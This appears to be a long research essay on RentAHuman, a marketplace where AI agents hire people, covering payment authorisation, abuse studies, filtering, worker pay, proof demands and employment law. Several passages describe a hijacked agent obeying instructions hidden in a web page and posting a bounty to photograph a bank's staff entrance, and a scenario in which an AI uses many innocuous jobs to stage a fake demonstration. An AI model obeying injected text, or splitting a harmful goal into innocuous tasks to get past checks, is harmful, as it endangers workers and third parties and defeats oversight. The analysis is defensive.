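She may also have had no right to spend the firm's money. *Provable Authority* (2026) addresses this by checking agents against the same record of who may approve what that the firm uses for its employees. Its system reserves the money, within limits on each transaction and on total spending, before it issues a single-use credential.

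South and colleagues consider plain language too ambiguous to be the only limit on an agent, because a phrase such as "sensitive data" can mean different things in different settings. They prefer precise, machine-readable rules about which resources an agent may use. A language model could draft these rules from the user's instructions, and the user would approve them.

This works well for a spending cap or a list of permitted websites but less well, as South and colleagues admit, for open-ended tasks, and physical errands are often open-ended. Software can reject a $30 bounty when the limit is $25, but it can't easily determine whether "photograph the entrance" will lead the worker onto private land. The system could ask the manager to approve doubtful cases one by one, but people who get too many such requests start approving them without reading them.

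Agents may also pass work on to other agents. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes credentials that an agent can narrow but not widen when it hands them on. If the manager's agent lets a helper spend $50 of its budget, the helper can't raise that limit to $100. Cryptography enforces the limit, but in some systems a language model may set it, and could set it badly.

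Payment companies have concentrated on authorising individual purchases. *Provable Authority* summarises the main schemes. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the user's authorisation is a signed "mandate". A hash ties it to the details of the transaction, acting as a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters those details. For a bounty, a mandate could tie the manager's approval to one price and, if the marketplace included it, to one task description. This would be stronger evidence of approval than a general set of limits.

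A weakness in AP2 has let someone use the same mandate more than once, for example by submitting copies at the same moment. *Provable Authority* credits Lan and colleagues with an extension that makes each mandate valid only once and checks that it is being used in the right context. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, standardises how agents check out. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants confirm which agent they are dealing with, which is closer to recognising known software than to proving that a user approved a task.

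These schemes mainly protect buyers, shops and banks from unauthorised payments. A worker might learn from a mandate that the payment was valid, but little about the customer.

RentAHuman's Stripe checkout link is a cruder form of authorisation. A payment through it is decent evidence that a cardholder agreed to that particular job, unless the agent has the card details and can use a browser. A wallet filled in advance may provide no evidence that its owner agreed to any particular job.

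### Ruling out a hijacked agent

A hijacked agent still has its credentials. Suppose the property firm's agent reads a web page where an attacker has hidden an instruction to get a photograph of the staff entrance at the bank next door. The agent posts another $25 photo bounty, and the marketplace accepts it because the key is the usual one, the manager is a real person, and the bounty is within the limits she signed.

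*Infrastructure for AI Agents* discusses certificates that could tell other parties about an agent's tools, abilities and level of human oversight. In principle, an auditor could also certify whether an attacker had planted instructions in what the agent read. But the auditor would need the agent's records, which may contain private information, and the certificate could be out of date by the time the agent read its next web page. According to the paper, some guarantees about an agent's behaviour may be impossible, in which case a certificate would only create false confidence.

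Limiting what a hijacked agent can do is more realistic. South and colleagues point out that rules enforced outside the language model still hold when someone has tricked the model. In the example, the attacker gets a photograph but can't spend more than $250 or continue after Friday. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes MiniScope, a system that keeps reusable passwords and keys away from the agent so a hijacker can't get the agent to hand them over. Mehta and Deshkumar go further and propose that the agent's own software require a person's approval for high-risk hiring.

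### Standards and law

Official standards are at an early stage. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, published a concept paper on agent identity on 5 February, four days after RentAHuman opened. NIST asked for comments on how to identify and authorise agents, audit their actions and prevent prompt injection. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference listing, reports more than 600 formal responses and mentions a planned demonstration project.

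In mid-November the project was still "Soliciting Comments", according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a page from NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre. SI stands for "super intelligence", the page's current term for AI. The centre wants to help organisations use their own agents securely, so the project may do little for someone who receives a $25 offer from a stranger's agent.

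Laws that make online marketplaces identify their users mostly concern sellers. For example, Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a marketplace to collect a trader's name, contact details, proof of identity, payment account and any trade registration number before the trader can offer goods or services to consumers in the EU.

On RentAHuman, however, the requester buys the service and the worker supplies it. A firm that pays for a photograph is not offering goods or services to a consumer, so the rule doesn't seem to apply to it. The rule would more naturally cover a worker who ran errands as a business for private customers. A lawyer could argue that a job offer is a service, but this would stretch the text's meaning. The Act also exempts marketplaces from this duty if they have fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets, unless they have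 a very large number of users. RentAHuman has a team of three, so it probably qualifies.

The US INFORM Consumers Act has a similar gap. It requires marketplaces to verify high-volume sellers of consumer products, but not people who buy or sell labour.

A rule in the EU's AI Act is closer to the worker's situation. It requires companies that provide AI systems meant to deal directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that agent IDs could help companies meet this duty. The rule could help a worker learn that a requester such as Clawdia is software, but it doesn't require anyone to reveal who operates it.

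## Can anyone verify what a task is for?

Nobody on these marketplaces can reliably verify what a task is for. An operator's identity can be checked against records such as a passport, a bank account or an entry in a company register, but the purpose of a task is usually in the operator's head or in private instructions to an agent. A bounty only has to describe an action, so "Photograph this entrance" could come from a delivery firm, a wheelchair user planning a visit, or a burglar.

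Researchers have read Clawdia's order for a cold drink in Barcelona in two ways, and the text doesn't show which is right. Mehta and Deshkumar's coders classed it as reconnaissance. Krook quotes the same listing, in which the agent calls the man "My human David", as an example of people using the site for "meme-worthy material".

RentAHuman does little to get customers to say what a task is for. On its home page in December 2026, it told them to set "the task, location, and proof you need", or to "post anything", but did not mention giving a reason.

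### A test of seven rules

Mehta and Deshkumar tested whether simple software could at least catch the obvious cases. They wrote seven rules using text patterns and numerical thresholds, and ran them on their 303 bounties from February 2026. A flag counted as correct if the coders had labelled the bounty abusive.

| What the rule looks for | Flagged | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to create accounts | 8 | 8 |
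| Shared login details | 4 | 4 |
| Contact or payment outside the platform | 18 | 18 |
| Help with login codes | 1 | 1 |
| Confidentiality or impersonation | 2 | 2 |
| Many spots at a low price | 35 | 34 |
| Social media follows | 5 | 5 |
| At least one of the seven | 52 | 51 |

The rules flagged 52 bounties, 51 of them correctly. This is good evidence that the abuse was crude and that nobody was filtering it. Requests for 100 new accounts with shared passwords stayed posted for their full listing period.

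The score is much weaker evidence of how the rules would do on new listings, because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after labelling the bounties and then tested them on the same bounties. They argue that this order prevents circularity. It mostly keeps the rules from influencing the labels, but the labels could still have influenced the rules, which is the bigger worry here. The rules may also have influenced two of the labels, because the researchers settled two borderline cases as abusive after the rules had flagged them. If they had decided those two the other way, the score would have been 49 right and three wrong.

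They also left obvious tests and spam out of the error count and did not report how many of those the rules matched. Since the site had no screening, posters had no reason to choose their words carefully. Mehta and Deshkumar themselves call the rules a "minimum viable baseline".

One rule, which flags bounties offering many spots at a low price, accounts for 34 of the 51 correct flags. It detects bulk buying regardless of the buyer's purpose, so a university that needed 200 people for a short survey might well trigger it. None of the seven rules describes reconnaissance, the largest class of abuse in the study. According to the paper, every abusive bounty matched at least one rule, so the calls to the library and the cold drink must have done so too, but it does not explain which rules they matched.

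YeckehZaare tested keyword rules on this market more fairly, although his rules looked for demands for proof, not abuse. His coders labelled the May listings without seeing what the software had matched. The software found 118 of the 158 listings that asked for a screenshot, but only 25 of the 241 that asked for proof of identity and 21 of the 151 that required repeated checks. It also matched 169 listings for proof of location, but human reviewers rejected 120 of them.

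The likely reason is that a request for a screenshot usually contains the word "screenshot", while a place name can appear in a listing for many reasons. Purpose should be even harder to identify, because a requester doesn't have to mention it.

A language model would account for context better than a keyword filter. Terac, a marketplace for paid tasks, already uses AI to check every listing. Terac's *Opportunity Policy* says the check covers "what participants see", including instructions, links and screening questions. This could catch a fraudulent job that avoids the usual vocabulary. But the AI has the same text as the participant, so if the text leaves out the task's purpose, neither can determine it from the listing.

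### Why rare harm is hard to filter

Mehta and Deshkumar's summary gives the rules' false positives as under 2%, meaning that one of the 52 flags was wrong. The rules wrongly flagged a smaller share of harmless bounties, one in 252, or 0.4%. On a site with less abuse, these two percentages could be very far apart.

The February sample had 51 harmful bounties and 252 harmless ones. A filter that caught 90% of the harmful bounties and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones would flag about 46 bounties correctly and five wrongly, so about 90% of its flags would be right.

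Now suppose one task in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 10,000 tasks, ten are harmful and the filter catches nine. It also flags 2% of the other 9,990, which is about 200. Only nine of its 209 flags are correct, or about 4%. The filter's error rates are the same as before, but there are far more harmless tasks for each harmful one. In general, if *p* is the share of tasks that are harmful, the share of flags that are correct is 0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*)).

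| Harmful tasks | Correct flags per 10,000 tasks | Wrong flags per 10,000 tasks | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 in 303 (February sample) | 1,515 | 166 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 200 | 4% |

To be right half the time in the last case, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless task in 1,100.

The right row depends on the harm. The February rate may be roughly right for fake accounts and followers, at least on a new site. Serious physical harm must be much rarer, since only one of the 303 bounties clearly asked a worker to track down a named person.

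The arithmetic is a strong argument against automatically blocking rare harms. If one task in 1,000 is harmful, a site would turn away 22 honest customers for each harmful task it stopped. The argument is weaker against having a person read the listings the filter flags, since 209 out of 10,000 is a manageable number. In February, RentAHuman hardly needed a filter even for that, because its public board had gained about 20 surviving listings a day and one employee could have read them all. But the employee, like the filter, would have had only the listing to go on.

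### Splitting a goal into tasks

Suppose a requester wants the price of every item in a supermarket and posts forty bounties, each for a photograph of one shelf. Each worker does something any shopper might do, and no listing mentions a price list. Only the requester, who receives all the photographs, can compile one.

Someone who read all forty bounties would probably work out that the requester was compiling prices, but they would not know why. A rival chain, a price-comparison website and an economist measuring inflation could all post the same forty tasks.

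Agents also routinely split large jobs into steps, and forty people finish a job sooner than one. A marketplace therefore can't treat splitting by itself as a warning sign.

*The Shadow Boss* (Lee, 2026) describes a possible future in which an AI agent directs workers through augmented-reality glasses, one small instruction at a time. Lee notes that the interface might leave out the wider context for innocent reasons, such as making the job easier to follow. A worker who only has to follow an arrow then has even less chance of guessing what the job is for.

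The paper is mostly eight constructed scenarios, which Lee calls "not predictions". In one, a lobbying group pays for an AI that posts thousands of jobs, each paying $100 to stand at a certain place for two hours in a blue shirt. None of the posts mentions politics. Drones film the crowd, and the AI presents the footage as a spontaneous demonstration. Some workers later learn they were part of a campaign they oppose.

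No one has reported this happening, and Lee accepts that the paper's findings are still hypotheses. But the scenario needs less new technology than the glasses suggest. The job description would fit in an ordinary bounty, and RentAHuman already sells campaigns in which people stand on street corners with signs. Money is a bigger obstacle, since paying 2,000 people $100 each would cost $200,000 before fees.

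In one of Mehta and Deshkumar's hypothetical attacks, one worker creates accounts and another uses them in professional settings, and neither knows that the other exists. They did not measure how often jobs are split this way. Their coders judged bounties one at a time, so a harmful job made of harmless parts would have counted as several harmless bounties.

### Linking the parts

A marketplace can spot related tasks much more easily than a worker can, because it has records of which account posted each one, how the requester paid, where and when the work takes place, and who did it. Lee's blue-shirt tasks would be easy to link because thousands of people would have bookings for the same place and hour. The supermarket job would show up as forty bounties at one address.

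GroundAssist's calls to the public library are a real example of tasks whose purpose remains unclear even after the bounties are linked. The system used two API keys, so a search by key alone could have missed some of the bounties. The shared name and similar instructions revealed the connection.

As an outsider, YeckehZaare could only group the May listings by display name, which gave him 469 groups but not necessarily 469 requesters. The platform could tell requesters apart more accurately by using its payment records.

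A marketplace can use accounts to link tasks only while requesters keep the same ones, and different people can post parts of one job. Each marketplace also has only its own records. If some of the shelf photographs came through RentAHuman and the rest through Upwork, each company would have an incomplete set, perhaps too small to stand out. A shared ID for agents would help link the tasks that honest agents post. Pooling records would help more, but competitors would also learn what each other's customers were planning and where workers had been.

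Investigators can match tasks by place and time alone, without a shared account, but some matches will be coincidences. The 303 February bounties form 45,753 possible pairs, and 10,000 tasks would form about 50 million. If a method wrongly linked one in 10,000 unrelated pairs, those 10,000 tasks would produce around 5,000 false links, including some at every busy square or railway station. Linking works best when investigators already have one suspicious task and want to find related ones.

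### What other checks can draw on

Other checks work from different information, so some of them can catch what a text filter misses.

| Check | What it works from | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | The requester's explanation | Proof that the explanation is true and complete |
| Rate limit | How many tasks an account posts, and how fast | The content of the tasks |
| Human review | The listing and the requester's answers to questions | Anything the requester hides |
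| Refusal by the agent's model | The operator's instructions and the agent's plan | Goals the operator keeps back, and listings typed by people |
| Monitoring by the AI company | Its customers' use of its models, on any marketplace | Activity on other companies' models |

A stated purpose is the easiest safeguard to add. Lee proposes a "why" button that would let workers ask the reason for an instruction. If the agent could not give one, the system would mark the task as high-risk and require a person to confirm it. This would catch an agent with no explanation, but language models are very good at producing explanations, and a dishonest operator could supply one in advance.

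A true explanation can also be incomplete. In another of Lee's scenarios, a worker wearing smart glasses delivers a parcel and slowly looks around the room. The delivery is real, but the client mainly wants a three-dimensional model of the home. Some honest requesters, such as a shop testing its own staff's service, have good reasons for secrecy. Requiring a statement of purpose would still be useful, because workers would have a specific claim to question and there would be a record if it turned out to be false.

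Mehta and Deshkumar recommend limiting how quickly each agent or API key can post, which would slow accounts that post in bursts. But a bounty with 500 spots counts as one post, so the limit would have to cover spots as well. Rate limits help against abuse that depends on volume, such as buying followers. They would not have stopped the search for a person in San Francisco, which needed only one bounty.

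That bounty is the best argument for human review. Unlike a text filter, a reviewer can ask the requester who the person is and why they need to be found, and can refuse the job without a convincing answer. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest requiring human approval for bounties that exceed a set price or number of spots, or that fall in certain categories. Category matters most for preventing physical harm, because a cheap errand can do more harm than an expensive advertising campaign.

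Reviewers would disagree with each other, though. Mehta and Deshkumar's coders initially differed on 24 of the 303 bounties, which is a lot when only 51 ended up labelled abusive. The paper also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, but both figures can't be right, because with 24 disagreements kappa can't exceed about 0.84. If each coder marked roughly a sixth of the bounties as abusive, kappa would be about 0.72, which is still decent agreement. But the coders were two researchers with shared categories and time to read carefully, and a moderator working through a queue might do worse.

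### The agent's model and its maker

The language model inside the agent may be the only checkpoint with access to the whole goal. If an operator tells an agent to compile a rival's prices, the model has that instruction before it writes any of the forty bounties. It could refuse at that point, or ask what the list is for. Once it posts the tasks separately, the marketplace has to reconstruct the goal from them.

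This only works if the operator is candid. If the operator gives the agent one shelf at a time, the model has no more information than a worker does. An attacker who has hijacked the agent can also supply a false reason.

The other limitation is that a model can't refuse a listing it had no part in. The impersonation offers came through the website, and people presumably typed most of the February bounties posted there.

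AI companies also set rules for how customers may use their models. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* addressed agents in August 2025. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* makes users responsible for what their agents do "through tools, browsers, or connected systems". That clearly covers a tool for hiring people, so a customer can't excuse a prohibited errand by saying that the agent arranged it or that a stranger carried it out.

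Much of the abuse in the February sample would break these rules if somebody used Claude to arrange it. The policy forbids fraud, misrepresenting professional credentials, and tracking people's physical location without their consent. An older help page, Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, lists artificial engagement on social media and the use of multiple accounts to evade detection. Marketplaces have had such rules for years. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy*, for example, banned illegal, harmful and fraudulent uses, but it is hard to know when somebody is breaking such rules.

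Anthropic has a team that monitors use and can warn, limit or suspend customers, and safeguards that can block some outputs as the model produces them. Its policy prohibits coordinating malicious activity across several accounts. Anthropic is better placed than a marketplace to notice some of this, because if two Claude agents post parts of one job on two different sites, both sets of instructions pass through Anthropic's service. The policy does not explain how the monitoring works or how often it succeeds, and the monitoring can't cover an agent that runs on another company's model or on a model the operator has downloaded.

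Another part of the policy treats employment decisions as high-risk, including hiring, rejecting candidates, setting pay and evaluating a worker's performance. A qualified person has to review the AI's recommendation before anyone acts on it, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved. It is debatable whether a $25 errand counts as employment. If it does, an operator who lets Claude choose a worker and judge the proof of completion without that review is breaking the policy, even if the task is harmless. The review is about whether the decision is fair to the worker, but the reviewer would also see the bounty and could ask what it was for.

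The other part covers physical actions performed by hardware. If Claude steers a delivery robot through a street without human approval, a qualified person must be able to watch the robot and stop it. That rule does not apply if Claude hires someone to carry the same parcel down the same street. Treating the two cases differently makes sense because a worker can decide to stop, but only if the worker knows enough to tell when they should.

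## What do workers earn, reveal and risk?

Most people with profiles on RentAHuman have probably never earned anything there. By the company's own figures from March 2026, there was about one finished job for every hundred profiles. Many listings also include requests for workers to reveal who they are or where they have been.

### What the work pays

In February, Mehta and Deshkumar found a median price of $25 per worker. Excluding two joke offers, prices ranged from $1 to $1,000, and 37.5% of bounties paid less than $10.

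The median overstates pay because it counts each bounty once, whether it has one spot or 500. Most of the filled spots were in a few large campaigns, mainly for likes and follows, and a follow typically paid about a dollar. The typical accepted worker therefore probably earned much less than $25.

Most bounties (86.5%) paid a fixed sum, so workers covered their own travel and were not paid extra for delays. One account offered $10 for photographs of a glacier, which would not cover the trip for anyone who didn't live nearby. Delivery riders have the same problem. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a survey of about 1,000 workers in Paris and Bordeaux, who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, about a third of the French minimum wage.

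Workers also spend unpaid time applying. Requesters had filled one spot for every 100 to 170 applications, depending on which of the paper's two application totals is right. At $25 per successful application, the average application would have earned 15 to 25 cents. More applications may have succeeded later, since 168 of the 303 bounties were still open, but anyone spending several minutes on each application was probably earning very little.

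Competition may have eased by May. The median bounty in February had 29 applications, but almost half of the 779 listings YeckehZaare studied had none. Workers may have lost interest, but requesters had also cancelled more than half of these listings, some perhaps before anyone could apply. YeckehZaare draws no conclusions about competition from these counts.

### Two days of looking for work

Wilkins reports in *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* that Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, tried to earn money on the site in February and made nothing in two days. Rogers first asked for $20 an hour, below the site's default rate of $50. Nobody contacted him, even after he cut his rate to $5.

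Rogers then applied for bounties. One offered $10 for listening to a podcast and tweeting about it, but he never heard back. Another offered $110 for taking flowers to Anthropic's office, and the requester accepted him almost immediately. He stopped replying when he discovered that the delivery was a publicity stunt for an AI startup. The agent behind the listing, Adi, sent him ten messages in 24 hours, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. Adi also wrote to his work email address.

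Rogers's last job was putting up Valentine's Day flyers, which turned out to be another advertising campaign for AI. He took a taxi to collect the flyers, but they weren't there, so he lost money.

Wilkins concludes that AI agents are a long way from replacing human managers, but one reporter's two days on the site in its first month are weak support for that. Rogers also chose to abandon the flower delivery, and might have earned $110 by completing it. He heard nothing when he asked for $5 an hour, which is better evidence about the market because his price can hardly have been the obstacle. Far more people were offering to work than there were agents looking to hire.

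### What workers gain

Some people do get paid. The person who held Weiler's sign in Budapest was offered $70 for two hours, several times Hungary's minimum wage. Gadget Review found one verified payment in the site's early days, to Pierre Vannier, for checking API keys in software settings files. Vannier runs an AI startup, so he is not a typical gig worker.

Joining the site also requires no degree, interview or long-term commitment, and workers can combine errands with another job. In February the bounties covered 46 countries, and most bounties allowed remote work. A $25 online task may be poor pay in San Francisco but good pay in Lahore, where local employers may not offer anything comparable.

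Workers set the hourly rates on their own profiles, as Becher points out. This gives them more control than Uber drivers have over fares, but only when someone wants to book them directly. On a public bounty, the requester sets the price and workers decide whether to apply.

Competition can also make workers' freedom to set their own rates less valuable. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang studied the freelance site Upwork and found that where AI can do much of the work, clients now choose freelancers more by price and less by experience, according to UCLA Anderson Review. This could hurt people doing online tasks on RentAHuman. It may matter less for errands, where AI can't do the main part of the job, although a huge surplus of workers would push prices down there too.

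Access is narrower than the list of countries suggests. The Iranian lawyer who wrote the JURIST commentary tried to register and found that bounties were not available in his country. The site also paid through ordinary cards and bank transfers, which exclude many people in countries under sanctions or with weak banking systems, often those with the most to gain from foreign income. Becher had reported in March that workers received cryptocurrency, so either the system had changed by July or the site offered more than one payment method.

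### Work without pay

A worker can complete a task on RentAHuman and never become eligible for payment. Suppose a bounty offers $1 for following an Instagram page and asks applicants to attach a screenshot as proof. Workers have to follow the page before they apply, so the requester gains followers and can then close the bounty without accepting or paying anyone.

Mehta and Deshkumar call this "engage-then-ghost". A dishonest requester could get hundreds of followers this way without paying them. Each worker loses only a dollar, which is rarely worth a complaint. The loss is more serious when the task is creating a fraudulent account, because the worker has also taken a legal risk.

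They infer that the practice is widespread and that requesters exploit it systematically. Their evidence is one trial, in which a requester never paid one of them for following an Instagram page, and the fact that 35 of 37 "completed" bounties had no filled spots.

The evidence shows that this can happen but not how often it does. A single application may have gone unanswered because the requester had received hundreds of others or had stopped using the site. Some of the "completed" bounties may have led to hiring elsewhere, since 18 of the February bounties told workers to make contact or get paid outside the platform.

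The risk of unpaid work also depends on the type of task. A requester can collect free follows, account registrations or sample designs from applicants, but can get a parcel collected for free only if an applicant sets off before being accepted. The paper does not report how many of the 35 bounties asked for work in advance. The case for widespread abuse would be fairly strong if most did, but abandoned listings would better explain the missing workers if most were deliveries or programming jobs.

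Workers who are accepted for a job can still have trouble getting paid. In March, an agent called Klawfman offered $270 for freeing a lobster. A content creator filmed himself releasing one into the sea, but later complained that he had worked on the job for two days without being paid. According to Futurism, the agent wrote that it had released the money from escrow. The people running the agent suggested that the payment had gone wrong because RentAHuman "barely works for human users". The creator and the agent could both be right, since money can leave escrow without reaching the worker.

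Mehta and Deshkumar propose that once people have applied for a bounty, the platform should not let the requester close it without paying or formally rejecting them. Workers would then at least get an answer. But a requester could still reject all 500 people who had followed the page, so the platform would also need to ban requesters from asking for finished work before they accept an applicant.

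### What listings ask workers to prove

Even an honest requester usually wants evidence that the job was done. YeckehZaare uses the term "proof burden" for what a listing asks a worker to submit, reveal or do so that completion can be checked. His coders looked for 13 requirements in the May listings. Eleven are types of evidence, and the other two are repeated checks and action in the physical world.

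| Requirement | What the listing asks for | Share of 779 listings |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Written confirmation or other text | 57.8% |
| Physical-world action | Doing something away from the screen | 48.5% |
| Photo | A photograph | 37.1% |
| Identity | Something that identifies the individual worker | 30.9% |
| Link | A web link | 29.7% |
| Video | A recording | 26.6% |
| Account | Signing in to, verifying or posting from an outside account | 24.4% |
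| Screenshot | An image of a screen | 20.3% |
| Recurring monitoring | Work, availability or evidence on separate occasions | 19.4% |
| Public post | Something the worker publishes for others to see | 15.8% |
| Location | Evidence of where the worker was | 10.7% |
| Financial | A purchase, receipt or account balance | 10.3% |
| Phone | A call or text message | 5.5% |

YeckehZaare also gives each listing a Proof Burden Score from 0 to 5. Coders start with a base tier from 0 to 4, using the highest tier that fits:

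| Score | Base tier | Share of listings with this final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No specified proof, or a brief written acknowledgement | 13.1% |
| 1 | Private text about the work, or a private link to it | 11.3% |
| 2 | A screenshot, photo or other evidence of the finished work | 12.5% |
| 3 | Video, public-post, account, location or financial proof | 6.9% |
| 4 | Identity proof, recurring monitoring, or certain combinations with physical action | 8.5% |
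| 5 | No base tier; a listing gets here through extra points | 47.8% |

The combinations in tier 4 are physical action with phone proof, with public posting or account use, or with location proof plus a photo, video or financial record. Coders then add a point for each of these conditions, up to a maximum score of 5:

- The listing asks for more than one of the eleven types of evidence.
- It combines physical action with any proof or monitoring.
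- It requires public posting or the use of an account.

For example, the property firm that wants pictures of empty shops might post this listing: "Photograph the front of 12 Mill Road and upload the photo with its GPS data. $25." The task requires physical action, a photo and proof of location, which puts it in tier 4. It gains one point for asking for two types of evidence and another for combining physical action with proof. The total is 6, so the final score is 5.

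Without the GPS data, the same job would start in tier 2, gain one point for physical action and score 3. If the firm also asked the worker to write "done" after uploading the photo, the text would seem to count as a second type of evidence and raise the score to 4. Few people would call a photograph of a shop and a one-word message "severe", which is YeckehZaare's label for scores of 4 and 5.

In total, 438 listings, or 56.2%, scored 4 or 5. These scores are decent evidence that requesters often attach several conditions to a job, but they don't show that more than half of the jobs were harmful or unreasonable. YeckehZaare acknowledges this, describing "severe" as a band on his own scale rather than a level of demonstrated harm.

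The coding also doesn't separate proof that a job was done from the job itself. The property firm needs a picture of the shop, so it would want the photograph even if it trusted the worker completely. A public post may likewise be the whole purpose of a marketing campaign. The score therefore measures what workers must expose to complete a job and get paid, including exposure that better checking couldn't remove.

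The number of listings scoring at least 4 is less sensitive to some of YeckehZaare's other choices. Identity proof automatically puts a listing in tier 4, and the definition covers much less than a passport scan. But 188 of the 199 high-scoring listings with identity proof reached 5, so most would still score at least 4 if identity proof were in tier 3. Removing the extra point for public posts and account use would move only 15 of the 779 listings below 4.

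The coders gave exactly the same score to 81.8% of the listings they read. A bigger concern is how much the results depended on definitions. In the first round of coding, the coders confused proof of location with physical action, so 25.9% of listings appeared to require proof of location. YeckehZaare discarded that round, and the corrected figure is 10.7%.

For a worker, the list of requirements is more useful than the score. The 438 high-scoring listings had 154 combinations of requirements. A listing that requires a face on video and one that requires daily check-ins may both score 5, but a worker might accept one and refuse the other. YeckehZaare recommends testing the checklist with workers before any site uses it.

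There is no clear evidence that workers avoid demanding listings. Listings with higher scores had slightly fewer applications per spot, but the difference disappeared once YeckehZaare accounted for how long each listing had been public.

### Do agents ask for more?

The site labelled some of the May requesters as agents or bots. These requesters asked for at least one of physical action, location proof or recurring monitoring in 75.0% of their listings, compared with 55.3% for requesters labelled human. This could mean that agents demand more from workers, but there is a simpler explanation.

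Of the 72 listings from agents or bots, 54 asked for at least one of the three things. All 54 asked for physical action, so the other two requirements added no listings to the agents' total. Location proof was rarer among agents, at 2.8% against 11.7%. The comparison mainly shows that agent-labelled requesters posted more errands.

Even that finding is uncertain, because YeckehZaare chose this combination of requirements after seeing the data. Trying enough combinations will usually turn up one that differs between two groups by chance. The agent labels are also unverified and appeared under few display names.

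The mix of jobs may explain much of the difference. Research fieldwork was far more common among the agent-labelled listings, and all 30 agent-labelled fieldwork listings met the test. YeckehZaare compared listings within the same job categories using an odds ratio, where 1 means no difference. The ratio was 3.9 with fieldwork included and 1.9 without it. The 95% interval for the 1.9 ratio ran from 0.8 to 4.3, so there may have been no difference outside fieldwork.

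The pattern held when he removed the busiest name, and again when he removed every name that appeared with both labels, which supports it. But these removals left even fewer agent-labelled requesters to learn from. On the overall score, the two groups hardly differed, with 58.3% of agent-labelled listings and 55.9% of human-labelled ones scoring 4 or 5. A new sample, with the comparison chosen in advance, could show whether agents really ask for different things.

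### Proof and privacy

A requester who cannot visit a place has to rely on what the worker sends back. A photograph used to be fairly good evidence of a visit, but it is weaker now that a worker can use an image generator at home to make a plausible picture of a shop front or alter an old one. Neither of the two studies measured how often workers on RentAHuman send fake proof, but workers have an obvious incentive to do so when a real visit takes an hour on a bus and pays $25.

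The requester can ask for evidence that is harder to fake, such as a video, a live call or the worker's location, but this usually reveals more about the worker. In February, the account requesting glacier photographs asked workers to preserve the EXIF data, which a camera stores in the image file and which includes the time and often the place. If a picture was taken at home, this data could reveal the worker's address.

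EXIF data is also easy to edit, and a dishonest worker can enter a false location with free software. Honest workers who leave the data in place reveal a real location, so requiring it may reduce their privacy without doing much to stop cheats.

Requesters could pay for better checks themselves. The property firm could hire two people to photograph the same shop separately and then compare the results, or send someone to inspect one shop in ten. But a second photograph would cost the firm another $25, while asking one worker for a video and GPS data would cost it nothing extra. An agent told to keep costs down would have a reason to ask for the video and GPS data, and the listing would still show a price of $25.

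The platform could check a worker's identity once and tell requesters only that the worker had passed, or confirm a location and then delete the coordinates. RentAHuman sells verified status to workers for $9.99 a month, so workers might have to pay for this kind of protection. A worker who did one job a month at the median price would spend 40% of that income on verified status.

Workers also have little control over what happens to the proof they submit. They may send a video of their face to an account whose operator they can't identify, and the platform can't delete a copy the requester has saved. A limit on how long requesters may keep proof would help with honest requesters, but would do little to stop someone who posted the job to collect identity documents.

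### Who is the employer?

An AI agent can choose workers, give them instructions and judge the results, but it cannot legally be their employer because it isn't a legal person. The employer could be the person or company behind the agent, or the marketplace if it exercises enough control. In many cases neither will be the employer, and the worker will count as self-employed. That usually means no minimum wage, sick pay or paid leave, and no employer's insurance if the worker has an accident on the way to a job.

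The Iranian lawyer in JURIST argues that software strengthens the case for treating workers as employees. Courts often look at how much a business controls the way people work, and an agent's precise instructions may leave workers little room for judgement. The UK Supreme Court relied heavily on Uber's control over its drivers when it ruled in 2021 that they were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage. An Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. France's highest court changed its position in July 2025, after Uber altered its app.

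Giving someone precise instructions does not by itself make you their employer, any more than ordering a cake for exactly four o'clock makes you the baker's. A RentAHuman worker who takes a single $25 errand, can refuse the next one and works for other customers looks much more like the baker than like an employee. The argument for employee status is stronger for someone who does daily tasks for the same requester and has to answer messages every half hour.

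Control on these sites is also divided between the requester's agent, which decides what the worker must do, and the platform, which runs the accounts, handles the money and settles disputes. A court may find that neither has enough control to be an employer, even if the worker has little freedom in practice. At Andon Market, by contrast, the clerks took instructions from an AI agent, but the company behind it guaranteed their pay.

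### EU and international rules

The EU's Platform Work Directive tries to make it easier for people to prove that they are employees by creating a rebuttable presumption of employment. When the facts indicate that a platform controls and directs someone's work, the law treats that person as an employee unless the platform proves otherwise, as Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* explains.

Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli wrote that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark,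 had not published a draft. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that are late, but a worker in Germany generally can't use an unimplemented directive against a private company.

It is unclear whether the directive covers RentAHuman. The directive applies to platforms that organise paid work by individuals and use automated systems to monitor them or make decisions about them. The text on EUR-Lex excludes services mainly for sharing assets or reselling goods, but RentAHuman is not one of these. The company could argue that it is only a noticeboard and that requesters organise the work. But it takes a cut of the pay, holds the money, rules on disputes and automatically rejects leftover applicants.

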